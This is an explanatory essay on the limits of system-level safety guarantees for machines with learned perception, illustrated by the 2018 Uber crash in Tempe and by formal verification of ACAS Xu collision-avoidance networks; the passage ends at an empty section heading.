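# Why Safety Is Hard to Guarantee Across a Whole System When Perception Is Learned

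## The argument for guaranteeing safety at the level of the whole system

Many cars, aircraft and robots use machine learning to interpret data from their cameras and other sensors. A neural network may pick out the pedestrians in a video frame, or estimate how far an aircraft has drifted from the centre line of a taxiway, and other software then brakes or steers based on the network's output. Such a network is a *learned component*, a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules an engineer wrote. But the whole machine has to be safe in its surroundings, and it is hard to say how far a test result or a proof about the network supports the conclusion that the machine is safe.

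*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US National Academies study of how learned components fit into safety engineering, defines risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is. It counts a system as safe when that risk is below what society tolerates in the given setting, even if some risk remains. The tolerated level can be very low. At the 2022 accident rate, a person could take a commercial jet flight every day for about 25,000 years before being in a fatal accident.

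### Modules in a closed loop

Engineers usually divide the software of such a machine into modules. Perception turns sensor data into an estimate of the world, such as the distance to an obstacle. Planning uses that estimate to choose a path, and control converts the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. Each module can have many parts. The National Academies committee describes a typical car architecture in which perception contains eight separate vision components. Their outputs go to further software that merges them and locates the car.

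The modules form a *closed loop*, because perception informs action and the action changes what the sensors pick up next. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, write the loop as one equation:

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t,\; g(h(x_t, e)))$$

Here $x_t$ is the true state at step $t$ (position, speed, the gap to the car ahead), and $e$ stands for conditions such as fog or low sun. The function $h$ covers the sensors and the network, and returns an estimate of the state. Planning and control are represented by $g$, which turns the estimate into a command, and $f$ is the physics that determines the next state. The controller sees only the estimate, never $x_t$. Errors also affect later images, because a car that overestimates the gap ahead brakes late and gets closer to the next vehicle than it should. Images taken that close may be scarce in recordings of ordinary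 careful driving.

A *system-level property* is a statement about the states this loop passes through. For lane keeping, Miao and colleagues define a state as unsafe when the car's distance from the lane centre reaches half the lane width. The system is safe for a given set of starting states and conditions if no run enters an unsafe state. A *component guarantee* is a statement about one part alone, such as an accuracy figure for $h$.

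Formal verification is the attempt to settle such properties by proof. It requires a model of the system, $S$, a model of the environment, $E$, and the property, $\Phi$, written as a *specification*, a statement exact enough for an algorithm to check. If $S$ does not satisfy $\Phi$ in $E$, verification normally produces a counterexample, which is a run of the system that breaks the property. *Reachability analysis* is used to prove that the property holds, by computing every state the system can reach and checking that none is unsafe. *Falsification* is a systematic search for a counterexample, but failing to find one does not prove that the property holds.

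### Changing the problem

In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) proposed an answer to what $\Phi$ should be when $S$ contains a neural network. They first circulated it in July 2016, and much later work starts from it. A specification for a module that tells humans from other objects would have to define, for every possible image, whether the image shows a human. Nobody has such a definition in terms of pixels, and engineers train networks on examples largely because they cannot write the rule down. A hand-written pedestrian detector would lack a specification too.

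Their proposal is to change the problem. Leave the network unspecified, and specify the behaviour of the entire system, or at least of a part large enough to admit a precise statement. For a car, the property might be that it keeps a minimum distance from every object while it is moving. Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, write this in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about quantities that change over time, using an automatic emergency braking system as their example:

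$$\mathbf{G}\,[\text{AV moving} \Rightarrow \text{dist}(x_{AV}, x_{env}) > \Delta]$$

The letter $\mathbf{G}$ means "at all times", AV is the autonomous vehicle, and $\Delta$ is the minimum safe distance. The formula does not refer to a camera or a network, so an engineer can evaluate it on any simulated drive, whatever software produced the drive, and it would still apply if the manufacturer replaced the camera with radar. It also distinguishes errors by their consequences. Labelling a bus as a lorry probably leaves the distance unaffected, but overlooking the bus may lead to a collision.

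However, the difficulty of defining objects such as pedestrians partly remains. The formula contains $x_{env}$, the position of an environment object, and someone has to decide whether a plastic bag, for example, counts as one. In a simulator this is easy, because the engineer put the objects there. On a real road, someone still has to define what a pedestrian is, but in the model of the environment instead of the specification of the network.

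In its $20 million funding call *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), the US National Science Foundation required every applicant to state an end-to-end notion of safety and the assumptions about the environment behind it. The foundation reasoned that fixed test sets offer only limited assurance in unprecedented conditions, and that verifying a learned component for all possible inputs may be impossible.

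### What a clear property leaves unsolved

With $\Phi$ in hand, a verifier still needs $E$ and $S$, and Seshia and colleagues were open about how hard both are.

The first difficulty is modeling the environment. Formal verification had its early successes with systems such as device drivers, where the boundary between system and environment is sharp and the verifier can let the environment do anything the interface permits. Rush-hour traffic has no such boundary, and it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter. If the model allows other road users to do anything, some car can always swerve into the one under study, so the verifier keeps reporting crashes that no design could have prevented. The suggested remedy is to start from $\Phi$ and find the weakest possible assumptions about the environment that are enough to guarantee it, choosing assumptions the machine can check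 while it operates. By 2017 this approach had produced preliminary successes in simple cases.

The learned component is also hard to model because of the size of the problem. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels, with 256 levels in each of three channels, can take $256^{1{,}800{,}000}$ different values. Tools that prove properties of neural networks can handle only much smaller problems. Based on a 2023 competition, the National Academies committee judged the leading methods to be orders of magnitude short of handling the perception models then in use. These proofs also cover only the network, while a proof about the closed loop must also account for how a scene becomes an image. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes pixel-level closed-loop verification as still difficult to scale. It describes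 purely statistical alternatives as too conservative, because they often ignore what engineers know about the machine's dynamics. Researchers therefore often use a *perception surrogate*, a simpler model that stands in for the camera and the scene, and must then argue that the surrogate behaves like the original.

Large systems are too big to verify in one piece, so engineers usually verify the components separately and combine the results through assume-guarantee reasoning. Each component has a *contract*, which is a guarantee that its outputs satisfy one condition whenever its inputs satisfy another, called the assumption. If each component's guarantee meets the next one's assumption, the property of the whole system follows from the parts. Engineers have such theories for digital circuits and embedded systems. In 2017 Seshia and colleagues wrote that none yet existed for systems that include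 AI. Their own argument shows why, since a contract for perception is a specification of perception, which they had advised people to stop trying to write.

Later work has narrowed this gap. Some researchers derive the contract from the system-level property, so that it specifies only how much error the controller can tolerate. The proof then covers any perception module that satisfies the contract, but it remains uncertain whether the real network does. Miao and colleagues report that researchers check this by sampling, because the network and its dependence on weather and light are too complex for proof. In their simulations of camera-based cruise control, a correction based on such contracts made 33 of 45 previously unsafe scenarios safe. They suspect that the other 12 still failed because the contract, which they had learned from data, did not cover all of the network's behavior.

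*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) quantifies the same doubt with a two-part guarantee. With confidence $1-\gamma$, the new environment falls within the verified model, and in that case the system satisfies its property with probability at least $1-\beta$. If conditions drift from those in the original data, the confidence $1-\gamma$ falls but the bound $1-\beta$ stays the same. This seems the honest way to state such a result. Peper, Miao and colleagues have so far applied it to a synthetic waypoint-following task and to "mountain car", a textbook exercise in which a small car builds momentum to climb out of a valley. Both are much simpler than driving in traffic.

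### What the usual component guarantees cover

Because proofs about whole systems are scarce, most of the evidence developers have is about components, and the most common kind is average accuracy. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) defines the error rate exactly, as the total probability, in use, of the inputs that the network gets wrong. This rate depends on where the machine operates as much as on the network, so the same detector can have one error rate in Arizona and another in a Norwegian winter. It also weights errors only by frequency. Training tends to lower the overall error by sacrificing accuracy on rare cases, which on the road include many of the dangerous ones.

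The National Academies committee compares a 5% error rate, which is excellent on the ImageNet benchmark for image recognition, with the failure rates below $10^{-9}$ that safety engineers can reach for critical subsystems. The comparison is vivid but loose, because mislabeling one image does not necessarily make a car fail. How many wrong labels it takes to cause a failure depends on the rest of the system.

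Sometimes a measured safety figure is due entirely to parts of the system other than perception. An earlier laboratory study of camera tracking near a robot had reported 0.0% false negatives (missed dangers) and false alarms in 65.0% of frames. *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026) traces this pattern to the stopping rule, which used a person's sideways position and ignored depth. Any tracker with accurate sideways localisation would be expected to miss no dangers under that rule and to stop the robot needlessly very often. The paper recommends also running the same rule on the true positions, to separate the rule's errors from perception errors.

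Tiny changes to an image can also change a network's output, and robustness proofs are meant to rule this out. Local robustness means that no perturbation $\delta$ smaller than a bound $\beta$ makes the output wrong for a given input $x$. Global robustness covers all inputs, but one version requires only that similar inputs receive similar outputs, so a network that outputs "empty road" for every image satisfies it. Stricter versions require correct outputs, but they also usually measure similarity in pixels, and fog or dusk changes nearly every pixel. Seshia and colleagues prefer to define similarity by the contents of the scene, such as cars, pedestrians and road features. This requires a way to generate an image from a description of a scene, and they called the work on this very preliminary.

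Calibrated confidence sounds like the most useful guarantee for a controller, but it again holds only on average. A component is well calibrated if the things it reports with probability $p$ turn out true with frequency $p$, so a controller can slow the car when confidence is low. Suppose a detector always reports 99% confidence, is right 99.9% of the time in clear weather and 90% of the time in fog, and meets fog in one frame out of eleven. It is perfectly calibrated because it is right exactly 99% of the time overall, but its error rate in fog is 10%, ten times the 1% implied by its reported confidence.

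### Ten misses in a row

A detector's average miss rate does not by itself determine how likely the whole system is to cause harm. Suppose that a detector misses a pedestrian in 1% of frames, and that harm requires ten misses in a row because a single detection gives the car enough time to brake. If the misses are independent, the probability that ten given frames are all misses is $0.01^{10} = 10^{-20}$. If they are fully correlated, so that missing the first frame means missing all ten, the probability is $10^{-2}$. These probabilities differ by a factor of $10^{18}$, although the detector's miss rate is 1% in both cases.

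Real detectors fall in between. Let $c$ be the chance that a detector that misses one frame also misses the next, and hold the overall miss rate at 1%. In this simple model, the chance of ten misses in a row is $0.01 \times c^9$, and a run of misses lasts $1/(1-c)$ frames on average.

| Chance that a miss follows a miss ($c$) | Average run of misses | Chance that ten given frames are all misses |
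|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (independent) | 1 frame | $10^{-20}$ |
| 0.5 | 2 frames | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| 0.9 | 10 frames | $4 \times 10^{-3}$ |
| 1 (fully correlated) | no end | $10^{-2}$ |

Most of the increase in risk occurs while runs of misses are still short. If a detector's misses last two frames on average, the risk is already fifteen orders of magnitude higher than if misses were independent. Developers usually measure the miss rate on unrelated still images, which gives no information about $c$.

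Whether misses cluster depends on what causes them. *The missing link* (2021) contrasts errors caused by rain, which one can treat as independent from frame to frame, with errors caused by the reflective surface of an oncoming car, which persist because the surface is still there in the next frame. Other persistent causes are easy to think of, such as an odd costume or a pedestrian half hidden behind a van, so independence looks like a poor default assumption.

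The run lengths in the example are also realistic. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) works through a scenario with a stopped car ahead as part of a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In that scenario, the tracking software loses an object after 9 consecutive misses, and 5 more lead to a crash. At a 1% miss rate, 14 independent misses in a row would have a probability of $10^{-28}$, which is too low to be credible for a camera.

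Simulation results are consistent with this. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports runs in which an automated car follows another vehicle while the simulator injects perception errors. The share of runs without a collision rose with detection frequency until that frequency reached about 75%, then levelled off. The length of the gaps in detection had a much larger effect. These scenarios are simple, and the 75% threshold may not apply to others.

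Failures can also coincide across components, as when glare blinds the camera while another module is performing poorly. According to Bensalem and colleagues, an overall error rate for perception is enough for the system-level argument if perception failures are uncorrelated with failures elsewhere, but if they may be correlated, the argument needs a claim about the particular input at hand, which is harder to supply.

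### Assumptions that nobody can check in advance

More data alone will not solve these problems, according to the National Academies committee. For a conventional component, an engineer writes down the required function and a tester checks the component against that document. For a learned component, the training examples serve as the specification. This specification is always incomplete because no one can collect an example for every combination of camera image and laser scan. Safety therefore depends on the network responding to an input that falls between training examples with an output between theirs, which the committee considers inherently difficult for some learning algorithms.

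Engineers try to contain the problem by defining an *operational design domain*, the set of conditions (roads, weather, speeds) for which they design the machine. A car might drive itself only on freeways, by day, in good weather. It then has to detect when it has left those conditions. Satellite positioning can identify the road, but judging the light or spotting fog may require another vision network, which is also learned and makes errors of its own.

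Even inside the domain, a car in an open world meets things that no one anticipated. The committee wants learned components to have novelty detectors. It notes that developers need examples of novel objects to test a detector, but will usually want to train on any examples they have, and then the objects are no longer novel. A network also tends to learn only the distinctions that its training required. If a new kind of object differs from familiar ones in a respect that never varied in the training data, the network represents it as something familiar and the detector misses it. Anyone who relies on a novelty detector's measured error rate therefore assumes that the novelties known today are a fair sample of those to come. According to the committee's Finding 3-7, no one can check such assumptions before deployment.

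The machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich has drawn the strongest conclusion from these facts: "Safety in an open world cannot be proved." He was commenting on *proveably safe self driving cars*, a post on the online forum LessWrong that argues formal proof can be of practical use in driving. Dietterich distinguished uncertainty due to familiar kinds of noise, which he regards as a solved problem, from uncertainty due to ignorance, which includes every sort of novelty. A proof of safety would need a perfect measure of that ignorance, he argued, and no such measure is possible.

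The post's author agreed with this as a general claim but said it did not apply to the post's narrower aim, which was to show that a car following certain rules would not itself cause accidents, given assumptions about its sensors and other road users. Dietterich then suggested the name "provable safety modulo assumptions" and proposed measuring progress by how much researchers can reduce the assumptions. The author retitled the post to match.

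The two positions are compatible. A verification result always holds relative to some $E$, so Dietterich's claim rules out an unconditional proof, which formal verification never offered. The claim is stronger as a practical warning. If the perception system cannot reliably detect unfamiliar inputs, a proof about the car can be valid while its most important premise is false, and no test before deployment will reveal which premise that is.

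### Why component work remains necessary

Developers who specify the whole system still have to improve the network. The National Academies committee concludes in Finding 3-8 that today's learned components are not yet good enough for safety-critical use, since the statistics behind them give too little weight to things that seldom happen. It calls for components that keep a verified level of accuracy throughout their operational domain. It favours dividing the domain into scenarios and engineering the training data for each, with much lower error rates where a mistake would do more harm. The accuracy target is partly a decision about the whole system, because developers have to weigh the cost of more data against the cost of catching errors elsewhere in the design.

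Bensalem and colleagues would have engineers first analyse and test the whole system, to find the risks that arise from interactions, and then analyse the learned component in detail. For the component they aim for a statistical guarantee that, with confidence above $1-\delta$, its probability of error is at most $\epsilon$. They regard a deterministic guarantee as infeasible in an uncertain environment, and they don't expect a network to meet even the statistical guarantee by itself. They would therefore pair it with a *run-time monitor*, a check that works during operation and triggers a safe response when something looks wrong. The monitor compares each new input with clusters of past inputs on which the network did well or badly. A monitor that rejected every input would make any network safe but useless, so its strictness has to be set according to the needs of the whole machine. One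 of their research questions is whether and how $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ for the component translate into a figure for the car.

Another, simpler reason comes from the work on robots that stop for people. A better stopping rule can add a margin for errors in a person's estimated position, and the margin can shrink as the estimates improve, but the rule cannot protect a person whom the detector never reports.

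## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe: a failure between the modules

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added its own automated driving system to the car, a Volvo XC90, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the crash in its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), and in a technical companion, the *Vehicle Automation Report*.

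Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 107 metres away, and the system tracked her until the car hit her. No sensor reported a fault. Yet for most of that time the car slowed only slightly, for a right turn it had already planned.

### The last 5.6 seconds

The perception software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". The system predicted an object's path from its tracking history (its earlier positions) and a goal that depended on its label. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally got the goal of following that lane. An "other" object got no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its tracking history, so it could no longer determine which way the object was moving.

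| Seconds before impact | Car's speed | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Other (lidar, a laser scanner) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the left lane |
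| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Herzberg was walking across the lanes from left to right, and until 1.2 seconds before impact no prediction had her more than partly in the car's lane. At 1.5 seconds, the planning software plotted a route around her on the right, the side she was walking towards. By 1.2 seconds that route no longer worked, and the system recognised an emergency.

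Uber had defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g), or for braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency the system first held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During the delay the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over, but the car gave her no alert. After the delay, the system would brake to its limit only if that would prevent the collision, not if it would only make it less severe.

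In Tempe, the car could no longer prevent the collision, so 0.2 seconds before impact it sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually. The operator took the wheel with 0.02 seconds left. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

Judging by the recorded speeds, the delay was probably not the decisive flaw. When the system recognised the emergency, the car was roughly 22 metres from the point of impact. If it had started braking at once, within Uber's limits, it would still have reached that point at about 30 mph, because the brakes would have needed more than a second to reach full strength. When the lidar first labelled Herzberg a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car had about 50 metres left and needed about 42 to stop within the same limits. A correct prediction at that moment would have let the car stop in time without emergency braking.

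### What each part did

| Part | Its job | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Radar and lidar | Detect objects and measure where they are | Detected her in good time |
| Classification | Label each object | Never labelled her a pedestrian |
| Path prediction | Combine goal and history, dropping the history when the label changes | Worked as designed, but never predicted that she would cross |
| Planning | Keep clear of predicted paths | Worked as designed, on wrong predictions |
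| Emergency logic | Wait one second, then brake hard only if that prevents a crash | Worked as designed |
| Operator | Watch the road and take over | Was looking down until about a second before impact |

Among the software modules, only classification performed badly, and misclassifying an object need not be dangerous if the planner still has an accurate prediction of where the object is going. The planner had no such prediction, because the prediction module needed an object to keep the same label long enough to build up a history, and classification did not keep the label stable for that long. A contract between the two modules would have included this requirement as a written assumption, which someone could have checked.

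The direct repair was to keep an object's earlier positions whatever its label, which requires no improvement in perception. A better classifier would also have helped, since a system that labelled Herzberg a pedestrian throughout might have predicted from her measured velocity that she would cross. But the software would still have discarded the history of the next object whose label changed. A classifier that consistently reported "bicycle", a reasonable label for someone pushing one, would have consistently produced a path along the lane. Uber's software also had no goal for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, and greater accuracy would not have added one. Better detection would have changed even less, since the system had already detected her.

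### Reliable parts and safe systems

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued for decades that engineers confuse reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, whereas safety depends on what the whole system does in its surroundings. Leveson (2011) writes in *Engineering a Safer World* that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety".

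*Safety*, a textbook chapter on software with learned components, borrows her example of a tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A relief valve can make the tank safer even if its walls are thinner and less reliable.

Accidents can also happen when every part works. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes a spacecraft lander whose legs vibrate as they unfold. The vibration triggers the touchdown signal while the craft is still in the air, so the computer switches off the thrusters and the lander crashes. Tempe is a less clear-cut example, because classification and the operator both performed badly. But in both cases, the software acted correctly on false information about its surroundings, which came from how its parts fit together.

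### Looking for unsafe control actions

Leveson's method for finding such problems in advance is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Traditional hazard analysis largely asks which parts might break. STPA, as Leveson and Thomas, in *STPA Handbook*, explain, also covers unsafe interactions between parts that have not failed. It has four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them, and the boundary of the system.
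2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what controls each process and what feedback comes back.
3. Find the unsafe control actions.
4. Work out the scenarios in which those actions could occur.

In the third step, *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* distinguishes four kinds of unsafe control action. A controller may fail to give a necessary command, give an unsafe one, give a safe one too early or too late, or stop a safe one too soon or continue it too long. The fourth step often involves the controller's *process model*, its internal picture of what it controls, because accidents often happen when that picture is wrong.

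For the Tempe car, the loss is the death of a road user, and the hazard is that the car gets too close to a person to stop. The control structure includes the planning software and the operator, but also Uber, which set the rules for both, and the state of Arizona, which set the rules for Uber. The next two steps then give something like this:

| Controller | Unsafe control action | Apparent assumption behind it |
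|---|---|---|
| Planning software | Did not brake while the car still had room to stop | The object was standing still or following the next lane |
| Emergency logic | Held back hard braking for one second | The alarm might be false, and the operator was watching |
| Operator | Steered and braked too late | The car could manage without her |
| Uber | Switched off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving | The operator would deal with emergencies |
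| Arizona | Required no application for tests with a person on board | That person made the test safe enough |

The first row leads directly to the safety requirement that the planner must receive a path based on all of an object's recorded positions. An engineer looking only for broken parts could easily miss this requirement, because the software that dropped the earlier positions had not malfunctioned.

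This analysis is easy after the crash, and STPA cannot guarantee that its users find every hazard or estimate how likely each one is. But Uber already knew about this hazard, even though its software could not represent jaywalking as a pedestrian's goal. The company's training course used motorised dummies to prepare operators for jaywalkers, and operators told the NTSB that they met jaywalkers routinely.

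### The operator, the factory brakes and the company

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. Her account was streaming a television show. She looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond.

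The board also listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its poor oversight of operators and its lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that rarely fails. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited two other contributing factors, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

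Uber had no safety division and no formal safety plan. It had cameras facing its operators but rarely reviewed the video, and investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's recordings before the crash. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one. Other companies such as Cruise used two at the time, according to Fortune (2019).

The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, again because of interface problems. Both systems had radars on the same frequencies, and the brake module had no way to prioritise conflicting commands from the two. In Volvo's simulations of the crash with the factory system on, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. These simulations assumed ideal sensors, so the figures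 are probably optimistic. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, restaged the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it.

In *Death By Uber 4*, the human-factors specialist Marc Green accepts the board's finding that repeated uneventful trips wear down a driver's vigilance, but finds it inexplicable that the board then named the operator as the probable cause and Uber as only a contributor. He has a point, because Uber's design made a person's sustained attention the main protection in an emergency, and the board itself calls humans "very poor" at monitoring automation. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, came closer to Green's view. According to IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019), he described the actions of both the software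 and the operator as symptoms of a deeper problem.

The board's remedies are also in some tension with Leveson's approach. The NTSB repeatedly calls for layers of redundancy, such as a second operator or the factory brakes. *Beyond Normal Accidents*, a paper from the MIT group that promotes STPA, describes other ways of removing hazards as more effective than redundancy. At Tempe, both approaches would have helped, but keeping the tracking history would have removed one cause of the danger, while a second operator could only have caught its effects.

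### A prototype with a design error

One could object that this was an immature test vehicle, and that dropping an object's history was simply bad engineering. If so, the crash is weak evidence about learned perception in finished products.

Both premises are right, but the design error was dangerous because labels kept changing, and learned classifiers normally produce an occasional wrong or unstable label. The NTSB considers object identification hard for any automated driving system, and concludes that developers should expect such limitations and manage them elsewhere in the design. The error was in how ordinary software handled perception's normal mistakes, and testing the classifier's accuracy would not have revealed it.

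Experience on the road did not reveal the fault in time either. Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. In the 18 months before the crash, its cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in automated mode, and the Uber car struck something in only two of them. More mature services have also had system-level failures, including the Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in 2023 and the Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses. A single crash cannot show how common such faults are, but it does show that a system with a good record can still have one.

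### Later designs and later analyses

When Uber resumed road tests in December 2018, its software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed and treated jaywalking as a possible goal for pedestrians. Uber had removed the one-second delay, and the car now braked hard even when braking could only soften a collision. Braking could also build up four times as fast. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, because Uber had moved its own radars to another frequency and the two companies had agreed when each system took priority. Two people rode in each car again, and a camera system alerted the driver and a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds.

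Uber replayed the crash data through a September 2018 version of the software. This version classified Herzberg correctly at 88 metres, predicted her path, and would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. It also included other changes, so the replay does not show how much the repaired interface contributed. Uber reported no rise in false alarms after it removed the delay, though by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop.

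Researchers have since applied STPA more directly to learned components. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) covers hazards that arise from a system's limitations rather than from faults. It lists an STPA-based method for deriving safety requirements for learned perception and a framework that models the entire driving system around a neural network. The Tempe crash involved hazards from interactions and from the way Uber developed its product. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), who applied STPA to three machine-learning systems, argue that studies of models or training data in isolation overlook both kinds.

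*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) recommends that every safety constraint a team decides to address have at least one controller responsible for it, either an automated safeguard or a person. Uber's design would have passed this check, since the operator was responsible for emergencies. A team therefore also needs to check whether the controller can do the job.

Newer designs make the control structure harder to draw. *UniSTPA* (2025) examines end-to-end driving, in which learning covers the whole path from sensor data to driving decisions, because earlier STPA studies had mostly looked at individual modules of conventional systems. An end-to-end network may have no hand-written rule that drops an object's history, but it may also have no explicit track or label for an analyst to inspect. *RL-STPA* (2026) describes a similar problem with controllers that learn by trial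 and error. The steps of STPA map clearly onto engineered components, but analysts have to reinterpret them for a trained network.

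## Aircraft collision avoidance: networks with proven properties, collisions in flight

Since 2017, researchers have been proving properties of a set of neural networks that tell an unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid another aircraft, whereas nobody had proved anything about the software in Uber's car. The networks have become a standard test for verification tools. They avoid the main difficulty of perception because they receive the other aircraft's distance, direction and speed as numbers instead of an image.

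The system-level property is also easy to state. The system should prevent near mid-air collisions (below, near-collisions), which occur when two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that fewer than one in ten near-collisions is an actual collision.

### A table compressed into 45 networks

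Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when a collision may be less than a minute away. The US Federal Aviation Administration has supported development of a successor, ACAS X. Its variant for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, can also advise turns. TCAS follows hand-written rules. For ACAS X, engineers assign a large penalty to a collision and small penalties to alerts, and an algorithm works backwards in time from the collision to find the action with the lowest expected penalty in every situation. The result is a large table of scores.

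The table for turns has seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the *intruder*), its direction, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, count 120 million grid points in the table. Each point has a score for each of five options: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees per second. The full table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers had reduced it to about 2 gigabytes, but it would have to be under about 120 megabytes to suit older certified aircraft computers.

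A neural network trained to reproduce the scores needed only 2.4 megabytes, about one-thousandth of the original storage. Most later work studies a version that uses 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. Each network has 300 internal units and takes the other five inputs.

The network does not copy the table exactly. Julian and colleagues trained it with heavier penalties for errors that could change which option scored best, and it then matched the table in 90–94% of cases where the table advises a turn, compared with 72–74% under ordinary training. Yet in millions of simulated encounters with sensor noise, the network did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency, because it smooths out artefacts of the table's grid.

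### Proofs about a single piece of advice

An engineer can inspect a table entry by entry, but a network also gives advice for every state between the entries. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a tool that proves statements about all the inputs in a region. Each unit in these networks outputs its input if that is positive, and zero otherwise. Once we know which units have positive inputs, the network is a linear function, which standard methods can handle. With 300 units there are up to $2^{300}$ combinations, so the tool leaves most units undecided and splits the problem into cases only where it has to. If it finishes without finding an input that violates the property, the property holds everywhere in the region.

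The team checked ten properties. Property 3 states that when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the network never outputs "clear of conflict", so it always commands a turn. This held for all 42 networks tested, and the proofs took just under eight hours in total. Property 8 failed on an input where a network disagreed with the table, and the team planned to retrain that network. Property 2 failed on 35 of 36 networks because they tend to repeat their previous advice even when the intruder is far away, which the team judged acceptable. So a network can violate a plausible-looking component property without endangering the aircraft.

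The reverse is more serious, and the exact definition of property 3 shows it. With distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second, the property covers these inputs:

$$1500 \le \rho \le 1800,\quad |\theta| \le 0.06,\quad \psi \ge 3.10,\quad v_{\text{own}} \ge 980,\quad v_{\text{int}} \ge 960$$

$\rho$ is the distance, $\theta$ the intruder's direction and $\psi$ its relative heading. The two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so even from 1,800 feet they are within 500 feet in less than 0.7 seconds. In that time a strong turn moves the aircraft about 12 feet sideways. If the two are at the same altitude, a near-collision is certain whatever the network advises. The proof is a useful check that training has not distorted the table's logic, but it does not show whether the advice keeps aircraft apart.

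A single-step property can guarantee separation if someone derives it from how the aircraft move. Let $N(s)$ be the network's advice in state $s$, and let $f$ give the state one second later. Suppose a set of states $C$ contains every starting state and no near-collision, and that

$$f(s, N(s)) \in C \quad \text{for every } s \in C.$$

Then the aircraft are still in $C$ after one second, so they are also in $C$ after two, and so on for as long as they fly. Property 3 doesn't connect one second to the next in this way.

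The hard part is finding a set $C$ that a real network respects. In a related approach, *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019) worked out, for each piece of advice, the region in which the aircraft can follow it and still escape later. Checking networks against these regions produced thousands of counterexamples, partly because the condition required a network to switch from one piece of advice to another at an exact point. The paper considers it impossible for any real network to do this in every situation, and proposes allowing a small region for the switch.

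*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) builds on an earlier proof that certain climb and descend commands are safe over unlimited time. It checks whether a network's advice always stays within those commands and finds that one vertical network's advice does not. After commanding a climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, that network could reverse and command a descent at the same rate.

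### Working backwards from a near-collision

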